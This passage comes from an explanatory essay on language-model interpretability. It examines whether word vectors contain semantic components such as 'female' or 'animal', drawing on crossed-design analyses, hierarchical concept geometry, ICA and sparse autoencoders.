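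The model's main weakness is its assumption that attributes are independent. The word "foal" is presumably far more common near "mare" than near "stallion", but about equally rare near "woman" and "man", so the effect of being female on a word's neighbours depends on whether the word refers to a horse or a person. Korchinski and colleagues note that the model also leaves out words with several senses, such as "bank", and attributes that form hierarchies. And although independent attributes produce parallelograms, a parallelogram does not prove that those attributes are parts of the words' meanings. The better-known capitals score among the highest of all categories, but few linguists would call France a semantic component of "Paris".

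### Parallelograms inside a language model

These theories concern static vectors learned from counts of neighbouring words. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for parallelograms in Gemma-2-2b, a transformer. They first used the latents of sparse autoencoders. Each latent has its own vector, which the autoencoder adds to its reconstruction when the latent is active. If there were latents for "man", "woman", "king" and "queen", their vectors might form a parallelogram. The researchers computed the differences between pairs of latent vectors and clustered the differences, hoping that each cluster would correspond to one relation, but they "found mostly noise".

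To find out why, they tested the model's own vectors for words with known relations, such as countries and their capitals. These also made poor parallelograms. In the earliest layer, word length was the largest source of variation among the differences between paired vectors. For example, "Switzerland" is much longer than "Bern", while "Austria" and "Vienna" are about equally long. The parallelograms became much cleaner when they applied linear discriminant analysis, a method that keeps the directions in which the relations differ most from one another and the pairs within a relation differ least.

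The result is encouraging but limited, because discriminant analysis requires pairs already labelled by relation and selects the directions that make those pairs agree. Some improvement is therefore guaranteed, and a convincing test would use pairs that were not used to choose the directions. The clean parallelograms were also in the model's word vectors, so they don't show that SAE latents are arranged this way. The experiment does show that an irrelevant property such as spelling can hide a shared step. Such a property could also contribute to an apparent shared step. Since "woman" is longer than "man" and "actress" is longer than "actor", a direction learned from such pairs may partly track word length.

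### Crossing the components

An analogy uses four words at a time and gives a right or wrong answer. A crossed design uses every combination of two properties and measures how far the vectors are from a sum. Write *M*[*i*, *c*] for the vector of item *i* in class *c*. The items might be adult and young, and the classes male and female. Then

*M*[*i*, *c*] = *μ* + *α*(*i*) + *β*(*c*) + *γ*(*i*, *c*)

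Here *μ* is the mean of all the vectors. The item effect *α*(*i*) is the average vector for item *i* minus *μ*, and the class effect *β*(*c*) is the average vector for class *c* minus *μ*. The interaction *γ*(*i*, *c*) is the remainder, so the equation always holds. If the additive claim is right, *γ* should be small.

Suppose that on one coordinate "man" has the value 1, "woman" 5, "boy" 1 and "girl" 3. The mean is 2.5. The female words average 4 and the male words 1, so the sex effect is ±1.5. The adult words average 3 and the young words 2, so the age effect is ±0.5.

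| Word | Value | Mean | Sex | Age | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| woman | 5 | 2.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| boy | 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| girl | 3 | 2.5 | +1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

To compare the effects, the researcher squares each one and divides it by the sum of the squares. The squares are 2.25 for sex and 0.25 each for age and the interaction, which gives shares of about 82%, 9% and 9%. For whole vectors, the researcher adds each effect's squares over all coordinates before dividing.

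The analogy woman − man + boy gives 5 − 1 + 1 = 5, but "girl" is at 3. It misses by 2, four times the size of the interaction, because the errors of all four words add up. The analogy would still pass the standard quiz. The result is exactly where "woman" lies, but the quiz excludes the input words "woman", "man" and "boy" as answers, which leaves only "girl" among these four words.

When a crossed design has two classes, the average difference vector is twice the class effect, and each pair's departure from that average is twice its interaction. Here woman − man is 4 and girl − boy is 2, so the average is 3, twice the class effect of 1.5. Each pair departs from that average by 1, twice the interaction of 0.5. A crossed analysis of male and female pairs therefore measures how well the average difference represents each pair.

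The eight words for people and horses cross three properties, so their full equation has a mean, three single effects, three interactions between pairs of properties and one interaction among all three. Whether "woman" and "mare" share a component depends mainly on how large the effect of sex is compared with the interaction of sex with species. If the interaction is larger, the representation of "female" mostly differs between people and horses.

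Shares also depend on the choice of items. Adding "king", "uncle" and "rooster" makes the items more varied, which increases the item effect and shrinks the share for sex even if the step from male to female is unchanged. A small share for the class effect is therefore not evidence against a component. The size of the class effect relative to the interaction is much more informative.

### Nouns, verbs and their interactions

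Houghton and colleagues carried out the most thorough crossed analysis so far, on grammar. Their items are words that occur in two grammatical classes, such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb. The item effect is what the noun and the verb "walk" have in common, the class effect is what the verb "walk" shares with other verbs, and the interaction is what belongs only to "walk" as a verb.

The researchers first tested the method on artificial languages, where they set the correct answer themselves. Each language had 60 words, each occurring in four classes and in many contexts. The next token depended on the word, the class, the context, and the interaction between word and class, and the researchers varied the strength of each. They trained 37,800 small networks, each with a single hidden layer, on these languages and analysed that layer.

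A stronger effect in the language generally produced a larger one in the network, but the two did not match exactly. The width of the hidden layer had the most influence on how much of the interaction a network represented. Networks with narrow layers lost part of the interaction, and the nonlinear ones among them also pushed the components onto overlapping directions. A linear network can't create an interaction from additive input. Nonlinear networks often developed one from languages that had none, but its median share was only 0.56% even in the widest layer.

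The researchers also tested the method without networks, using vectors they constructed from known components. When they included an interaction of 20%, the method recovered a median of 20.3%. The measured shares should therefore be close to what the vectors contain, even when a network has not copied its language accurately.

They then analysed six transformers in two families. The three Pythia models had trained on about 300 billion tokens of varied text. The three BabyLM models had trained repeatedly on a corpus of about 100 million words, meant to resemble the language available to a child. One comparison used 78 words that occur as both noun and verb, and the other used 49 nouns that occur as both subject and object. At the deepest layer, the item, class and interaction effects had the following shares across the six models:

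| Effect | Noun or verb | Subject or object |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 66–85% | 83–90% |
| Class | 5–10% | 4–8% |
| Interaction | 10–24% | 5–9% |

These are shares of the part of the vector that depends on word and class. When variation from context is included, the item effect accounts for 19% to 38% of the total and the interaction for 2% to 8%.

For nouns and verbs, the interaction is larger than the class effect in every model. More of the vector for "walk" as a verb is specific to that combination than is shared by all verbs. According to the paper's text, this isn't true for subjects and objects, but its detailed figures show that the interaction is slightly larger there too in five of the six models. The interaction for nouns and verbs is about twice as large in the Pythia models (23% to 24%) as in the BabyLM models (10% to 12%). This may be because the Pythia models were trained on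 more text and could learn more about particular combinations, though the two families also differ in other ways.

These shares imply that difference vectors are far from parallel. If each pair departs from the average step in a direction of its own, the typical cosine similarity between two difference vectors is roughly

class share / (class share + interaction share)

For nouns and verbs in Pythia 1.4B, the class share is 8.6% and the interaction 24.2%, which gives a cosine of about 0.26, or an angle of 75 degrees. That agrees with the weak parallelism in static vectors. Words can share a direction and still form poor parallelograms, because the average over 78 words can be clear even when no single word follows it closely.

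The class effect and the interaction both grow with depth. Static vectors cannot show the interaction, because "walk" has the same vector as a noun and as a verb. Some of the interaction is probably an ordinary difference in sense, as with "watch", which means a device as a noun and an activity as a verb.

Houghton and colleagues also tested whether the components lie in separate directions. They projected the item effects onto the class direction and measured the share of their squared length that remained, which would be zero if the two were entirely separate. For nouns and verbs it was between 0.35% and 0.67%, and the figures for subjects and objects were similar. This was 4 to 13 times what a random direction would give, but removing the class direction would still leave more than 99% of the item effect intact, so the word and its class are separate for practical purposes.

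The interaction partly overlaps with the item and class effects. Between 11% and 24% of it lay within the space spanned by those effects for nouns and verbs, and between 7% and 18% for subjects and objects, which was 3.5 to 11 times chance. Changing a vector along the class direction will therefore probably disturb some of what is specific to particular words.

The probes described earlier show that the interaction also carries information about the class. Their accuracy was 0.94 for nouns and verbs in Pythia 1.4B. For subjects and objects, it was 0.84 in the same model and 0.80 in the largest BabyLM model. With scrambled labels, accuracy was between 0.50 and 0.52. As with nouns and verbs, context explains only a small part of the interaction between word and role. A linear prediction from the preceding position accounted for 13% of it in Pythia 1.4B and 12% in the largest BabyLM model. This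 prediction used the same linear function for every word, so it would miss any effect that a context has on one word but not on others. A more flexible predictor changed the figures by at most 3 percentage points.

These experiments tested only grammatical classes in English text, not semantic components such as "female" or "adult". Extending the results to such components is an inference, and there are reasons to expect them to behave differently. "Walk" is the same token as a noun and as a verb, so its spelling, frequency and other peculiarities count towards the item effect. But "man" and "woman" are different tokens, so the item in a crossed design for sex would have to be the pair. Anything peculiar to one of the two words, such as the use of "man" for people in general, would then count towards the interaction, which could be large even if the model's representation of sex were perfectly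 additive.

A fair test of "female" would need several words in each cell where English has them, such as "woman" and "lady" for adult female humans. The peculiarities of single words would then partly average out, while a real interaction of sex with age or species would remain. This is hardly possible for horses, because "mare" has no common synonym.

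## Testing whether general categories are contained in specific ones

The components in a traditional table are also categories. Every woman is a human and every mare is a horse. If word meanings have parts, the vector for a specific word should therefore contain the model's representation of the general category. Word pairs can't test this for "human", because subtracting "man" from "woman" cancels everything the two words share.

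Researchers have recently proposed several precise definitions of containment. The general category might be a vector that all its members share, a vector that a linear map can produce from each member, or a region of the space that contains the members.

### A shared vector and a step at right angles

Earlier work on directions relied on opposites such as male and female. But many properties, such as "is an animal", have no natural opposite, and Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) set out to handle these too in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They studied unembedding vectors. A transformer stores one of these vectors for each token and uses them at its output. The model's score for a token *y* is the dot product of the final contextual vector ℓ with the token's unembedding vector *g*(*y*), and the probability of *y* is proportional to exp(ℓ·*g*(*y*)).

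Angles between these vectors have no meaning until researchers choose how to measure them, because stretching every unembedding vector along one axis and shrinking every final vector to match changes the angles but not the probabilities. The usual choice is whitening, which subtracts the average unembedding vector from each one and rescales the results so that the vocabulary varies equally in every direction.

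In the whitened space, let ***a*** be the vector for the category animal. Adding it to the final vector should make the model more likely to produce an animal word and leave unrelated properties alone. Its dot product with *g*(*y*) should be the same positive number for every animal word and zero for other words. Let ***b*** and ***f*** be the vectors for bird and fish. Moving from fish to bird should change which kind of animal the model names, but not the probability that it names an animal, so ***b*** − ***f*** should be at right angles to ***a***. Park and colleagues make the same claim about the step from the general category to the specific one:

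(***b*** − ***a***)·***a*** = 0

This is a strict form of containment. It implies ***b***·***a*** = ***a***·***a***, so the vector for bird extends exactly as far along the animal direction as the vector for animal does. In two dimensions, for example, animal could be (2, 0), bird (2, 1) and fish (2, −1).

Sets of alternatives such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish should form the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four. Categories with several levels should form polytopes (solids with flat faces) that combine these simplices.

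Park and colleagues tested the theory on 957 categories from WordNet, using vectors from Google's Gemma model. They estimated each category's vector from the tokens that WordNet lists under it. For each linked pair of categories, they then measured the cosine between the general category's vector and the step from it to the specific category's vector. The cosines clustered near zero, as the theory predicts.

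### How much high dimension explains

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular. In the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma 2B, the cosine between them typically has a magnitude of about 0.02. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that both the right angles and the polytopes follow trivially from this. In their experiments, random, meaningless categories formed simplices just as the animal categories did. After whitening, even the unembedding vectors of an untrained model showed the same geometry.

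I think the objection is right about the simplices. Any four points form a tetrahedron unless they lie in a plane, so we learn almost nothing about mammals and fish from finding one. The objection also weakens the claim about ***b*** − ***f***, since an unrelated ***a*** would be nearly perpendicular to that difference too.

High dimension alone does not make the step from general to specific, ***b*** − ***a***, perpendicular to the general category's vector ***a***. If ***a*** and ***b*** are unrelated and equally long, they are perpendicular, but ***b*** − ***a*** points partly away from ***a***, with a cosine of −0.71 rather than 0.

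The main problem is that the list of animal words includes all the bird words, so the two estimates use some of the same vectors. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* concedes this point in its answer to the high-dimension objection. It describes a baseline that shuffles the unembedding vectors among the tokens. A "specific" category might then contain dog, sandwich and running, and the "general" one might contain those words plus France, scientist and diamond. The right angles remained even though these categories are meaningless.

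An example with simple averages shows why. Suppose the vectors for "animal", "bird" and "fish" are equally long and mutually perpendicular, so the words have nothing in common. If the vector for the animal category is the average of all three, and the vector for the bird category is just the vector for "bird", then the difference between the two category vectors is exactly perpendicular to the animal category's vector. The WordNet test uses a more elaborate estimator than an average, but the shuffled baseline suggests that it behaves similarly.

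Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, give a different explanation, which does involve meaning. They assume that words close together in WordNet occur together more often, and confirm this in text. The association falls off roughly exponentially with distance *d* in the hierarchy, and for a small tree of organisms they fit the curve

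1.967 × exp(−1.235 *d*)

Their theory treats these values as the dot products between word vectors, so it predicts the whole arrangement of the vectors. Apart from a component that mostly reflects depth in the tree, the largest source of variation should separate animals from plants, and the next largest should separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They tested this on many 15-word trees from WordNet. Both word2vec-style vectors and Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors matched the prediction much better than they did with shuffled labels.

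They also repeated Park's right-angle test on vectors made purely from the fitted curve, with no language model involved. The cosines were again near zero, but not exactly zero. Pairing each category with a random "parent" moved them well away from zero. That baseline can't show whether the hierarchy or the overlap in words produces the near-zero cosines, because a random parent usually doesn't include the child's words, so the pairing removes both.

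The fitted curve makes it possible to work out a small example:

| How the vectors for animal and bird are made | Cosine between the step and the animal vector |
|---|---|
| Two unrelated vectors of equal length | −0.71 |
| Averages of unrelated words, with "bird" among the animal words | 0 |
| The single words "animal" and "bird", from the fitted curve | −0.60 |
| Averages over "animal", "bird" and "fish", and over "bird" alone, from the fitted curve | −0.04 |

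In this example, the vector for the word "bird" does not contain the vector for the word "animal". The near-right angle appears only when an average over animals replaces the word "animal". Park's category vectors also summarize many words, so even a perfect result would show that "bird" contains what animals have in common, but not that it contains the meaning of the word "animal".

Anyone repeating the test should estimate the two vectors from separate words. The reply in *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense* also proposes splitting the data for this reason. With separate words, the cosine should fall to about −0.58 if the words in a category share no component and the general category has twice as many words as the specific one. If the words do share a component, the cosine should stay near zero as long as the categories are large.

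### A linear map from the specific to the general

Each unembedding vector represents a single token, so using them excludes most names and many ordinary nouns. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) instead used contextual vectors from the middle layers, which can represent words and names with any number of tokens.

Their method starts from a specific item, such as Osaka, and its parent, Japan. For each kind of link, they approximate what the model does between an earlier layer and a later one by a linear map:

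parent vector ≈ *W* × (child vector) + *b*

They estimate the map *W* from eight examples by averaging how small changes in the child's vector affect the parent's. They then run it backwards to turn the model's vector for "Japan" into a direction among the vectors for cities. They assign each test item to the parent whose direction has the largest dot product with the item's vector.

The researchers trained separate maps for each level of the hierarchy and each of five domains. They split each domain into training and test data near the top of its tree, so a map trained on places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania was tested on places in Asia and Africa. A map therefore could not easily succeed by memorising pairs.

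They also tested whether the model uses the directions. In a prompt about Paris, they subtracted the direction for France from the vector at "Paris" and added the one for Germany, at every layer. The edit succeeded if the model then gave Germany a higher probability than France. For Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

| Domain | Correct parent | Correct parent, standard linear classifier | Successful edits |
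|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Research topics | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| People | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Organisations | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Organisms | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The comparison favours the ordinary classifier, which was trained on some of the test data because it can't predict a category missing from its training data. The linear map still did better in every domain. However, the comparison included only items for which the model had first picked the right parent in a multiple-choice question. The figures therefore describe how models represent knowledge they can already express, not how much of the hierarchy they have learned.

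Sakata and colleagues also compared Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B on items that all four had answered correctly. For organisms, the maps found the right parent for 75% to 90% of items. Edits succeeded in 65% of cases for Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, but only 12% for Qwen3 14B, the largest. The hierarchy is easy to read from Qwen3 14B's vectors, but the edits rarely change its answer. The model may use the information nonlinearly.

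The maps worked best with about 150 to 250 dimensions, out of 3,072 to 5,120. A map trained on one domain often found the right parents in another, but edits made with it succeeded much less often, and almost never for some pairs of domains. This counts against a general-purpose "is a kind of" operation. It matters less for a component like "human", which only has to recur among words for people.

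As evidence about word meanings, the test's main weakness is its choice of items. Shohei Ohtani is a baseball player, but that isn't part of what his name means. Osaka is part of Japan, which is not a case of one category including another. Only the organisms are related to their categories as "mare" is to "horse". In one of the errors that the paper prints for Llama 3.1 8B, the model correctly classifies dolphins as cetaceans but then classifies cetaceans as fish. Separate maps for each level can disagree in this way, but the error would be impossible if the representation of "cetacean" strictly contained that of "mammal".

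The edits also don't test whether the broader category stays the same. Park's right angles predict that changing a baseball player into a soccer player should leave the category "athlete" unchanged, but the measure of success compares only the old parent with the new one.

### Concepts as regions

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) comes closest to the traditional table. It combines linear directions with formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that starts from a table of objects and attributes. Xiong notes that the objects can be words and the attributes can be semantic components. A concept is a set of attributes together with every object that has all of them.

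Each attribute *m* works like a linear probe, with a direction *d*(*m*) and a threshold *τ*(*m*). Its condition on a word's vector, *v*·*d*(*m*) ≥ *τ*(*m*), cuts the space in two and keeps one side, called a half-space. If the directions are independent of one another, shifting all the vectors by the same amount moves every threshold to zero. A concept with the attributes *Y* is then the region

*R*(*Y*) = { *v* : *v*·*d*(*m*) ≥ 0 for every *m* in *Y* }

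A point is in the region for "human" if it passes the human threshold, and in the region for "woman" if it passes the thresholds for human, adult and female. The region for "woman" therefore lies inside the region for "human", and adding "female" to "woman" does not change its region. Park's requirement is stronger, because every member must extend equally far along the general category's direction.

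Xiong proves that such attributes always form a lattice, an ordering in which any two concepts have a most general concept below both and a most specific one above both. But the proof works for any table of pluses and minuses, so random directions with random thresholds would also give a lattice. The evidence therefore has to come from testing whether the directions match real attributes and categories.

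He tested this in five domains of WordNet. For each attribute, such as "can fly", discriminant analysis found the direction that best separated the words with it from those without it, and the threshold lay halfway between the two groups. A second test used the attributes to decide whether one category includes another. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, where F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score out of 100:

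| Domain | Objects | Attributes | F1 for attributes | F1 for inclusion | F1 for inclusion, baseline from average vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 7,342 | 100 | 82.5 | 77.1 | 66.7 |
| Plants | 7,704 | 145 | 82.4 | 70.4 | 63.8 |
| Food | 2,506 | 184 | 80.1 | 75.4 | 55.7 |
| Events | 1,009 | 60 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 59.1 |
| Cognition | 2,802 | 107 | 75.0 | 69.6 | 56.8 |

Random directions scored between 45 and 51 on attributes. Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B gave similar results on attributes, but Mistral was weaker on inclusion. Mistral scored 57.1 on plants, below the baseline's 60.5.

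The attribute scores depend on labels from GPT-4o, because WordNet lists no attributes. GPT-4o generated the list of attributes and labelled which objects have each one, making about 2.7 million decisions. An F1 of 82 therefore measures agreement between Llama's vectors and GPT-4o's labels. If GPT-4o labelled every bird as able to fly, a direction that only detects birds would score well, and classing penguins as able to fly would count as correct. Such errors would raise the scores, whereas random ones would lower them. A human check of a few hundred labels, chosen to include penguins and other exceptions, would show how serious this problem is.

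The inclusion test is better evidence, because WordNet supplies the correct answers. GPT-4o still influences it through the directions. Each concept *A* gets a profile *π*(*A*), a list of its average projections on all the attribute directions, scaled to length one. The degree to which *A* falls under *B* is

Inclusion(*A* in *B*) = Σ *φ*(*π*(*B*, *m*)) *σ*(*π*(*A*, *m*)) / Σ *φ*(*π*(*B*, *m*))

where the sums run over the attributes *m*. Here *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns a projection into something like a probability, and *φ*(*x*) = log(1 + e^*x*) gives more weight to the attributes that are strong in *B*. The idea is that *A* falls under *B* if *A* has whatever is important in *B*.

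The formula sometimes gets the direction wrong. In an invented example with the attributes human, adult, young, female and male, "woman" has equal pluses for human, adult and female and equal minuses for young and male. "Human" has a plus for human and zeros elsewhere, like the ± in a traditional table. After scaling, "woman" falls under "human" to degree 0.54, but "human" falls under "woman" to degree 0.56, when the first score should be higher. The weights vary too little, so the score depends heavily on *A*'s average projection and only slightly on *B*. The formula evidently works better on real profiles, since the test beat chance, but some of that success may come from general and specific words having different averages.

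The paper also makes a mistake, or at least has a mismatch, in how it combines concepts. The meet of two concepts is what falls under both, so the meet of bird and predator should be bird of prey. The region definition gives this result because the meet has to satisfy the attributes of both concepts, *R*(*Y*(*A*) ∪ *Y*(*B*)). The graded version instead takes the smaller of the two projections for each attribute. Suppose bird scores 1 for flying and 0 for hunting, and predator scores 0 for flying and 1 for hunting. The minimum is then 0 for both attributes, which describes something that neither flies nor hunts.

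The minimum is the right rule for combining degrees of membership. If an animal is a bird to degree 0.9 and a predator to degree 0.4, it is reasonable to call it both to degree 0.4. But a profile lists what a concept requires, and a concept that combines two others has the requirements of both. Taking the minimum keeps only the requirements the two concepts share, which gives a more general concept above both, called the join. The paper uses the maximum for the join, but the maximum would be closer to the meet.

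Xiong reports that, on 200 pairs per domain, his operations ranked the correct meets and joins higher than both baselines did. The printed examples are less convincing. The joins for dog and wolf do look general, with "predator" and "animal" among them. But the meets for dog and wolf include "terrier" and "puppy", and those for horse and zebra include "mare" and "filly", even though no terrier is a wolf and no mare is a zebra. These look like words close to the first member of each pair. Rerunning the test with the minimum and maximum exchanged would be worthwhile, because if the scores hardly change, the lattice isn't producing them.

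### Members that are hardly typical

If "penguin" contains "bird" just as "robin" does, a model that learns something new about all birds should apply it equally to both. People, however, extend a new property more readily to robins than to penguins, even when they agree that both are birds.

In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2025) tested four models with questions about an invented property, such as whether robins are daxable given that birds are. They used 4,032 pairs of categories, and in half of them the second category belonged to the first. The non-members ranged from very similar to very different. For birds, they included bees and cabinets, respectively. When similarity was based on people's odd-one-out choices, the models preferred the right answer for 79% to 85% of the pairs, and their tendency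 to answer yes correlated with similarity at 0.59 to 0.68. Some correlation is unavoidable because members are usually more similar to the category than non-members are, but the models also tended more toward yes for similar members than for dissimilar ones.

The researchers then looked for the part of the vector that encodes "B is a kind of A". They trained a rotation of the space and copied some of the rotated coordinates from one question to another. Copying from a question about birds and robins into one about birds and orchids should change the answer from no to yes. On a balanced set of pairs, copying gave the expected answer in 80% to 85% of cases. This rate fell to between 63% and 67% for dissimilar members and similar non-members, where chance is 50%. When similarity was measured from text, the rate fell by only about 3 to 5 points.

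Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models entangle category membership with similarity. Part of the fall may also occur because the models find these pairs harder even without any copying. Still, the result fits poorly with Park's version of containment, in which "penguin" and "robin" extend equally far along the bird direction. It fits better with thresholds, since "penguin" could pass the bird threshold by a small margin.

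Any such margins may not match human judgements. Shani and colleagues reported in 2026 that language models recover the boundaries of human categories but little of their typicality, which is how good an example of a category people consider each member to be. People consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, for instance. A direction for "bird" could therefore separate birds from other animals and still rank the birds in an order most people would find strange.

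## Searching for components without naming them first

A researcher who tests named components can only find the ones they thought of. For example, a list of male–female pairs would not reveal that a model sorted words for people by something other than age and sex. Other methods start from the vectors alone. They look for a set of directions that describes many vectors compactly, and the researcher then works out what each direction represents.

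### Sparse codes and "queen"

The idea is older than today's language models. In a 2018 paper, Arora and colleagues wrote each static word vector as a sum of about five directions, chosen from a learned dictionary of about 2,000. For a word with several senses, such as "tie", different directions corresponded to different senses. Zhang and colleagues applied a similar method in 2019, found directions that looked more like semantic components, and used them to improve scores on word analogies.

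*ICA Lens* provides the closest published look at "woman" in a recent model. It uses independent component analysis (ICA), which relies on the fact that a sum of many unrelated quantities tends to follow a bell curve. If a direction mixes many properties, the values of words along it should therefore form a roughly bell-shaped distribution. If a direction represents only female, the values should be near zero for most words and high for a few. ICA whitens the vectors, then rotates the axes until the distributions along them are as far from bell-shaped as possible.

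The paper applied this to all 248,320 static vectors of Qwen 3.5 2B and listed the five strongest ICA components of some familiar words. These are the main ones it describes:

| Word | Shared with its partner | Other strong components |
|---|---|---|
| queen | Royal | Woman, Female; Letter Q |
| king | Royal | Letter K; word form; common words |
| mother | Parent; relation to children | Woman, Female; Birth, Pregnancy |
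| father | Parent; relation to children | Men, Male |
| actress | Act; Film, Movie; Builder, Creator | Woman, Female |
| actor | Act; Film, Movie; Builder, Creator | action and activity |

For "man" and "woman", the paper reports shared components for person and gender components that distinguish the two words. These roughly match human and female in the traditional analysis, but the paper mentions none that corresponds to adult. "Brother" and "sister" have no dedicated sibling component, but they share components labelled "Friend", "Son, Daughter" and "Parent".

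A ruler, a relative and a film performer have little in common except being female, so the repeated label "Woman, Female" is good evidence for a shared direction, provided it names the same ICA component each time. However, all the words tested refer to people, and "mare" might well give a different result.

The letter components are another case where spelling obscures a difference in meaning that word pairs share. The difference queen − king includes the change of initial from K to Q, while actress − actor includes no change of initial, so the two would differ even if the model represented sex identically in both pairs.

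The table lists a male component for "father" but not for "king" or "actor". The paper ranks components by size regardless of sign, so a strongly negative female component would also have been listed. The missing male component makes sense for "actor", because the word often refers to women, but that explanation doesn't work for "king". However, "King" is also a surname, and kings appear in chess and on playing cards, so maleness may rank lower among the components of "king" than among those of "father". Each list has only five components, so a male component in sixth place wouldn't appear.

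All of this depends on labels that people wrote after looking at the words and contexts with the strongest readings. In a random sample of 150 ICA components from three models, annotators labeled 142, 127 of them with high confidence. A second expert then wrote new sentences to test those 127 labels and judged 121 supported and 6 partly supported. This is encouraging, although the second expert knew the original labels. Only five of the 150 components came from static vectors, and "Woman, Female" wasn't among them.

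*ICA Lens* also compared ICA with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on two tests from SAEBench, a standard benchmark suite. ICA did about as well as SAEs at concentrating information about a topic in a few components. It did better on targeted probe perturbation, which deletes the components most associated with one category and checks whether this harms a classifier for that category more than classifiers for other categories. Chanin (2026) concludes in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that nobody should use this test to evaluate SAEs. When the test deleted 500 components, SAEs scored worse the longer they had trained. When it deleted 50, rerunning it on the same SAE with different random seeds gave scores whose standard deviation was 23% of their average. ICA's better score on this test is therefore weak evidence in its favor, and *ICA Lens* itself cites the audit and warns against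 relying on the test alone.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

ICA can't return more components than a vector has dimensions, but a model that uses superposition represents more properties than that. A sparse autoencoder can have a dictionary many times larger. Its encoder turns a vector *x* into a list of latent activations *z*, and its decoder turns the list back into an approximation *x*′:

*z* = ReLU(*E* *x* + *b*)

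*x*′ = *D* *z* + *c*

Training sets the matrices *E* and *D* and the offsets *b* and *c*. The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each latent is either silent or has a positive activation. Each column of *D* is the vector that one latent adds to the reconstruction when its activation is 1. In the original design, training minimises the average over many tokens of

loss = |*x* − *x*′|² + *λ* (*z*₁ + *z*₂ + *z*₃ + …)

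The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by *λ*. If the columns of *D* could have any length, doubling every column and halving every activation would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Many SAEs therefore keep each column at length one.

Some newer designs replace this penalty with a limit on how many latents can be active. A TopK SAE keeps only the *K* largest activations for each token, and a BatchTopK SAE keeps an average of *K* per token across a batch. In all these designs, activating one more latent either increases the penalty or means another latent has to stay inactive.

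Even when a model builds its vectors by adding a few directions out of a large stock, the most economical description may not use those directions, which are the ones the search is meant to find. Suppose a model built the vectors for the eight test words exactly as a componential analysis would, each as the sum of three perpendicular directions of length one: human or horse, adult or young, and male or female. An SAE with one latent for each of these six directions activates three latents per word, for a penalty of 3. An SAE with eight latents can give each word its own latent. Each word's vector has length √3, so that latent needs an activation of only about 1.73. Both SAEs rebuild every vector perfectly, but the penalty is 42% lower for the SAE with one latent per word.

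A latent that fires only on "woman" doesn't show that the model represents the word as a single unit, because even perfectly additive vectors can produce such a latent. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) call this feature composition and give the example of a latent for "red triangle" instead of separate ones for "red" and "triangle".

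An SAE with 16,000 latents can't have a separate latent for each of the 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary, so many words have to share latents. A common word like "woman" is more likely to get its own latent than a rare one like "filly". An SAE could therefore make "filly" look like a combination of components and "woman" look like a single unit only because "woman" occurs more often.

A latent's label also needs testing. In Gemma 2 2B, *ICA Lens* found an ICA component that its annotators labelled "Female-centered narrative". The nearest SAE latent had a cosine of 0.73 with it, but Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues latents, described the latent as positive affirmations and encouragement. When the researchers tested the latent, "She's passionate about books, travel, beauty, and all things cheese" gave an activation of 99.5. The same sentence about a man gave 77.0, and one about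 a man who likes cars, football and video games gave 40.75. Changing the hobbies lowered the activation more than changing the person's sex did, so the latent responds to sex, but even more to subjects that people associate with women.

### Splitting

If a small dictionary has one latent for female words, a larger one may have several, perhaps for female pronouns, female relatives and women's names. Bricken and colleagues first described this splitting in 2023. It happens for the same reason as before, which is that fewer latents need to be active. One latent for women's names can represent both "name" and "female", whereas a general latent for "female" would have to be active alongside another.

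*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports a simple case from Gemma Scope, a large public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. The researchers were looking for latents that detect a token's first letter, and in one SAE they found two for L, one for tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and one for tokens that begin with a capital.

They detected such splits by training a probe on the single most useful latent, then the best two, then the best three. If an extra latent raised the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03, they counted it as part of a split. The second latent clearly raised the score for the letter L but made little difference for N, where one latent was enough.

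The same method would work for the concept "female". Someone who stopped searching after finding a latent for "she" and "her" might wrongly conclude that the model has a component for feminine pronouns but none for female in general. A probe on several latents could show that the dictionary covers female words well, with each latent covering some of them.

Chanin and colleagues don't consider splitting a serious problem, because the pieces are still easy to identify. But a claim about shared components depends on whether the pieces have anything in common. Bussmann and colleagues point out that when a latent for punctuation splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, each new decoder column still implicitly includes the punctuation direction. If "female" has split in this way, the columns for female pronouns, relatives and names should all point partly in the same direction.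 If they don't, "female" may be one English label for several unrelated properties.

Splitting also makes the number of latents a poor guide to the number of components. Bussmann and colleagues cite Leask and colleagues' finding that when a dictionary doubles in size, only about a third of the latents in the larger one represent something new. The rest represent much the same information as the smaller dictionary, but more sparsely.

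### Absorption

Splitting at least leaves several clear latents. In absorption, the general latent remains and appears to work, but it does not activate on certain words that it should cover. A small calculation shows why this lowers the loss.

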